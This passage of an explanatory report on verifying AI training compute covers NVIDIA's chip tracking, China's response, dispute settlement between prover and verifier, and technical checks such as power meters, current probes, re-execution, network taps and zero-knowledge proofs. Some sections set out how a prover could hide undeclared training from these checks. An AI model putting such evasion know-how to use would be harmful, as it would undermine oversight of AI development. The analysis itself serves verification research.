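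Neither side appears to have published a resolution. Experts cited in TMTPOST's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the meeting as an early supervisory step, not a formal investigation. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, though the notices were not an outright ban, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In September, the regulator told companies to cancel orders for a different NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

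China later softened its position on NVIDIA chips. By January 2026, it had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, which described the decision as balancing China's need for AI chips against support for its own industry. The chips' value may have outweighed the perceived risk, so the decision does not show that the regulator accepted NVIDIA's assurances.

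The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced exported chips. In July 2026, Beijing condemned a plan to add three export-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, notes that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. The group argues that software under the owner's control could use a signal's travel time to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles, without a backdoor.

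A prover may not be able to judge what a vendor can do from its public position. In March 2026, an industry group that includes NVIDIA called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not comment.

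On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the US Commerce Department uses its location and identity records in audits. These companies will know about the monitoring, but their consent means less if they could lose access to chips by refusing. The requirement makes China's concern about tracking more credible, but it doesn't support the allegation about remote shutdown, because the tool's agent only reads data.

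A prover might also worry that a tool introduced to check location could later be used to report activity, since the same agent can export tensor pipe activity. An agreement could limit this risk by listing the permitted counters and requiring the prover's approval for additions. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They list open-source, carefully vetted designs for on-chip security as an unsolved engineering problem. Such designs would let a prover rely less on the vendor's assurances.

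### Why a prover might agree

Access to chips is already a strong incentive to accept monitoring. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. A government could similarly make compute records a condition of selling a model in its market. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market, although it does not require counter readings.

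Monitoring can also help the operator. Lambda, a cloud company that tested Fleet Intelligence before its general release, told NVIDIA that the alerts caught failures and early warning signs. A developer that already collects tensor pipe activity to find idle chips could share a total with little extra work.

Measured totals could exempt some developers from legal duties. Suppose the developer of the 28-day run had not measured its utilisation and had assumed 50 percent, as in the Commission's worked example. It would estimate 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, although its true total is just below. To show that the true total is below the threshold, the developer would have to disclose its recomputation settings, because the executed count, which includes recomputed operations, is above it.

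States have a different incentive, because each can demand the same evidence from the other. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, where both parties would gain from cooperating but neither can trust the other to. Verification can make cooperation possible. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became feasible partly because of new ways to verify missiles. A state that accepted monitoring of its data centres would get information about its rival's in return. This exchange is less attractive if only one side depends on a foreign chip maker, as China does when it uses NVIDIA's chips.

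### Settling a disputed gap

Any of these incentives could fail if provers expected to be punished for honest discrepancies. The parties can prevent many disputes by agreeing on the counting rules and tolerance before a job starts. The prover should also commit to a hash of its training code and keep the raw readings, restart logs and software versions until the challenge period ends. Fleet Intelligence keeps the copy on the server for 24 hours by default, which would be far too short.

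Missing readings also need a rule, such as counting every missing period as if the chips had run at their peak speed. If the 28-day run lost an hour of readings from all 10,000 chips, this rule would add 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.3 percent of the executed total. An honest prover could tolerate that occasionally, and would have a reason to prevent longer gaps.

If a gap exceeds the tolerance, the prover should see the readings and the verifier's calculation before anyone makes an accusation. A joint reference run can then test whether the expected count was wrong. Suppose the verifier expected 9.84 × 10^24 executed FLOP, including padding but not recomputation, and measured 1.31 × 10^25. The two sides could run 500 steps of the committed code on the same chips. A result of about 5.4 × 10^19 executed FLOP per step would explain the whole gap. A result of only 4.1 × 10^19 would mean that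 the chips did a third more work than the declared steps required, or that the readings from the full run were wrong.

At 10 seconds a step, the test would take about 83 minutes and 13,900 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the original run. The verifier could pay for it if the prover turned out to be right, which would discourage careless accusations.

If the parties still disagreed, someone independent would have to decide. The chip vendor would be a poor choice because it sells to the prover and may have caused the error. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, many disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. The agreement excludes disputes over a finding by the IAEA's board that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The parties to a compute agreement would have to decide whether arbitrators could review the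 most serious findings, which a prover would most want to challenge.

The parties should also keep a disputed gap confidential while they investigate it. At Tokai, a calculation error accounted for most of the plutonium that Japanese scientists had publicly reported missing three months earlier. A developer accused of hiding a training run could lose customers or a chip licence before the verifier withdrew the accusation.

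## Checks that do not depend on the prover's counters

A joint reference run can reveal a mistake in an expected count, but it cannot show that the counter readings are genuine. The verifier needs evidence from another source to check that, such as a power meter, a device on the network or a rerun of part of the job. This evidence is also useful when the prover is honest, because it is subject to different mistakes than the FLOP count. For example, if a developer declares the wrong number format, its FLOP total may double, but the power meter reading stays the same.

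Most of these checks help establish what the chips were doing. Few measure how much computation the chips did, and those that do are much less precise than counters.

| Check | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Energy used | The meter, and an assumed range of energy per operation | Limits calculated from tests on A100s |
| Current probe | The pattern of current in a GPU's supply cable | The probe, and the recordings used for comparison | Tests on one H200 |
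| Timing and memory probes | How quickly a GPU completes a set task | The response time expected from that kind of chip | Tests on single GPUs, without error rates |
| Re-execution | Whether a sample of the declared training gives the declared result | The data centre that repeats the work | One to five years of development, by a 2024 estimate |
| Network taps | Hashes of the data on a link | The taps, and the absence of other links | A design without a working device |
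| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a committed calculation is correct | The cryptography, and evidence linking the proof to real chips | Works for small fine-tuning steps |

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the supply cable limits how many operations the chips can have performed. The relation is roughly

E = r × C + E₀

where E is the measured energy, C the number of operations, r the average energy per operation and E₀ the overhead, such as cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The limit on C is loose because r varies. Transistors use energy when they switch, so r depends on how many of them each operation switches and on the square of the supply voltage. The number of switching transistors depends on the number format and the data, and the voltage usually rises with the clock speed.

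Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on an A100 by running a matrix multiplication with 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the format, 1.88 with the data and only 1.04 with the memory location. They could not control the clock, so they used device physics to estimate a factor of about 1.5 for voltage.

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, so one kilowatt-hour could represent anything from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations. Even when all the work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so a counter total that was too low by nearly half could still look consistent with the electricity used. The power estimator tested on V100s had smaller errors, but it dealt mainly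 with ordinary training jobs.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared work a verifier might be unable to exclude in the worst case. They express the result, β, as a share of the operations the machine could have done at peak speed in the declared format. It is the smaller of two limits:

β = min{ [h(r_max − r_min) + ΔE₀/C_max] / r_u , (1 − h)γ }

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work used, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation. ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, C_max is the machine's capacity over the period, and r_u is the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation. γ is the ratio of the chip's peak speed in the format of the undeclared work to its peak speed in the declared format. The left-hand limit comes from the energy that the declared work might not account for, and the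 right-hand limit comes from the time that the declared work left free.

For declared 16-bit work on an A100, the worst-case ambiguity is 1.16, when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. It can exceed 1 because the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit floating-point numbers. This is an upper bound that real chips may not be able to reach, but experiments with runs of equal energy confirmed that the true ambiguity is at least 0.41.

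The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below includes the conditions above it.

| Condition | Bound |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The verifier has repeated the declared work, measured its energy, and knows the clock speed of the original run | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work would use at least as much energy per operation as a real transformer layer in 8-bit numbers | 0.071 |
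| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

Obtaining the clock speed is the main practical obstacle. A verifier might get it from a signed reading, a rule that fixes the clock, or an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these ready to use. Without the clock speed, repeating the work leaves the bound at about 1. The verifier's chips must also resemble the prover's. Three other A100s gave results within 2 to 3 percent of each other, but the researchers did not compare different GPU models.

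The 0.071 and 0.059 figures also depend on assumptions that the verifier cannot confirm with a power meter. If the verifier could instead assume that any undeclared work used 16-bit numbers, as frontier model training probably would, the 1.16 figure would fall to 0.66 and the 0.34 figure to 0.23.

All these figures come from A100s in a single cluster, and the researchers used the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. They did not extend the bound to many chips. If it held for 10,000 A100s running for 28 days, 1.16 would correspond to 8.8 × 10^24 operations and 0.059 to 4.5 × 10^23.

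### Recognising work from its current

Power readings identify the kind of work better than they measure its amount. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to test a method for tracking this rhythm. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it, and nobody has yet tested it on a real facility.

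A probe on one GPU can pick up much finer detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight language models, plus 25 other conditions, including an idle chip.

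A classifier first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was 97 percent accurate on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of a step, when the chip updates the weights and is limited by memory speed. Most of the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kHz, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment. Disguised training was harder to recognise, and the classifier detected only 48 to 88 percent of the hardest kind until the researchers added a rule to look for weight updates.

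Kimpson used the same kind of probe but recorded continuously, for 23.4 hours in total, which made it possible to measure how quickly his monitor reacted. The monitor compares a chip's current with recordings of the chip's declared work. When those recordings covered all the declared work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

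The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The monitor raised no alarms in the 28 minutes of declared text generation, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to six an hour. At even one alarm an hour per GPU, inspectors of a 10,000-GPU cluster would have to handle 240,000 a day.

Kimpson also tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. The version built to resist disguises labelled all prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A verifier therefore can't assume a classifier will work on a new set of jobs, even on the same model of GPU.

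Neither study of electrical current provides a way to estimate FLOP. The probe does not register a steady current, so it cannot even measure average power. It must also be inside the server, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the verifier would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Neither study tested one probe on several GPUs at once, so a large cluster might need thousands of probes unless the verifier checked only a sample of chips.

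### Timing and memory probes

The verifier can also send a GPU a task and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of task. Three keep the chip busy: searching for an input whose hash is below a set value, multiplying large matrices, and repeatedly squaring a number. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer takes longer. On an H100, the matrix task slowed down more when a larger language model was running alongside it.

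The verifier does not have to repeat a matrix multiplication to check the answer. To test whether A × B = C, it can choose a random vector x and compare

A(Bx) with Cx.

Checking the product of two n × n matrices with one random vector takes about 6n² operations, instead of the 2n³ needed to multiply them. Monfared and colleagues used matrices with 32,768 rows and five random vectors, so the check took about one two-thousandth as many operations as the multiplication.

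The remaining task tests the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable time, requests a hash that depends on that data and on a new random number. The answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own. When a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the test data out of the GPU's memory, the verifier could detect this from the delay.

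These tests could support a claim that a chip was idle or had room only for small jobs, but they are less suitable for checking a large training run. The three computing tasks use power and slow the chip's other work, while the memory test leaves little space for a model. Since every step of a large run waits for the slowest GPU, a task on one chip could delay thousands of others. Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the tests would give false alarms or miss other work, and they do not treat a correct answer as proof of what else the chip was running.

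### Re-execution of sampled segments

Unlike these measurements, re-execution can confirm that the declared training took place. The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the second checkpoint, which the prover committed to during the run.

The compute needed for this check depends on how often the prover saved the model. Suppose the 28-day run on 10,000 H100s had about 242,000 steps of 10 seconds each, and the verifier wants a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of the segments.

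| Interval between checkpoints | Storage for the weights | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (every step) | 97 petabytes | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.6 petabytes | 7% |
| 1 hour | 0.27 petabytes | About a third |

The storage figures assume 200 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A full checkpoint would be larger, because training also needs running averages of past changes to each weight. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that a verification system should cost less than 10 percent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. Ten-minute checkpoints would probably meet the 10 percent target if the verifier spread the repeated work over a similar period.

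Repeating a computation faithfully may still give a slightly different result. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and GPUs do not always use the same order. The verifier can accept small differences or require the prover to fix the order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that fixing the order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Some ways of dividing a model among chips would slow training much more, because the available settings for exact repeats reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 percent.

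Matching checkpoints are strong evidence that somebody did the declared training, but they do not show which chips were used. A prover might also try to fabricate a record that passes the test. Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting helps by limiting the computation available for fabrication.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to install taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. The system would work as follows:

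1. A device at the boundary hashes all the data that enters or leaves.
2. The verifier receives and time-stamps the hashes, while the prover stores the data.
3. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover supplies the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same data.

The design works without a processor that both sides trust. The prover can use optical splitters to see everything the device sends to the verifier and confirm that only hashes leave. Each side can also check the other's equipment by repeating its calculations. The verifier would still need physical monitoring to ensure that the data centre has no other connection.

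A tap at the cluster boundary gives no direct evidence of work whose results stay inside. If a developer trained an undeclared model and left it on the cluster, the hashes would not reveal it. Taps between servers would be more useful for checking training, because the chips exchange results at every step. The verifier could use these taps to confirm the number of steps, then multiply it by the FLOP per step from a reference run to estimate the training compute, but the taps would miss traffic between GPUs in the same server.

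Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. So far they have only simulated it in software. The simulation ran at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second. They found that a determined operator could still get some information out, mainly because AI outputs are hard to reproduce exactly.

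Scher and Thiergart describe a way to limit traffic instead of recording it. The operator would divide its chips into small groups with slow connections between them, so the groups could not exchange results fast enough for an ordinary large training run. This would suit chips that serve users, but not a cluster with a declared training run that needs fast connections.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

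Re-execution and network taps both require a secure facility to handle the prover's data. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that requirement. The verifier can check such a proof quickly, but generating it takes far longer than running the calculation it covers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 242,000 steps would take almost seven years.

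Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it changes only a small add-on, as LoRA does. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per 2,048-token step. The verifier could check the proof of one step in about 8 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. A step of the 28-day run processes about 33 million tokens. If proving time grew only in proportion to the tokens, proving each step would take more than three days on the same equipment, before allowing for a larger model or for updating all its weights.

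Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by instead having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text. The developer commits to the model, and then the auditor chooses the text. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could support a claim about a model's abilities but not about its training compute, because different amounts of computation can produce equally good models.

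Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could become practical for large training runs if the verifier checked only samples. They cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. In their design, the developer commits to the training specification, data and initial weights before the run. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results while network taps hash the traffic between servers. The verifier then chooses a step, the developer repeats it, and a proof is used to check randomly chosen numbers against the hashes. If 1 percent of the numbers in a step were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would have about a 10^−20 chance of missing them all.

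Each proof would also update a running FLOP total, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total exceeded the developer's declared limit. Because the total comes from the committed specification rather than a measurement, it would confirm how many FLOP the declared procedure required but would not show other work on the same chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model on a $100 million budget, mostly from making the calculations exactly repeatable. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass at a useful scale, and failing to solve it could force them to redesign the whole system. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across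 several data centres, so it would not yet cover much of today's frontier training.

### Re-execution combined with a counter total

Suppose the developer of the 28-day run stores all its activations and recomputes nothing. It declares 9.6 × 10^24 model FLOP. Padding raises the expected count to 9.84 × 10^24, and the counters show exactly that figure. The verifier wants to know whether the same chips also trained an undeclared model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

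The counter total cannot rule this out, because the developer might have completed only four-fifths of the declared job and used the remaining operations for the other model. Re-execution cannot rule it out either, because samples from the whole run may confirm that all the declared training took place, but not that the chips did no other work.

Together, re-execution and the counters rule out another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work on these chips. Re-execution shows that the declared job ran in full, which accounts for about 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP, and the counters show that the chips executed no more than that. With a standard error of 3 percent in the comparison, the verifier could reliably exclude undeclared work of about 10^24 FLOP or more on these chips.

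*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same reasoning to all of a developer's data centres, so that the developer could show it had trained no model above a threshold.

A verifier that did not trust the counters could use a power meter instead, but the limit on undeclared operations would be much looser. Even with re-execution and a known clock speed, the A100 bound of 0.34 would allow about 8 × 10^24 undeclared operations on a cluster of this capacity.

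Recomputation also weakens the argument, because it changes how many operations the chips execute but not the weights they produce. Suppose the developer had declared full recomputation and the counters showed the expected 1.31 × 10^25 FLOP. That total would be consistent with the declared run, but also with a run without recomputation plus 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work. The checkpoints would match in both cases, so the verifier would need further evidence, such as genuine counter readings for individual steps, which would be about a quarter lower without recomputation.
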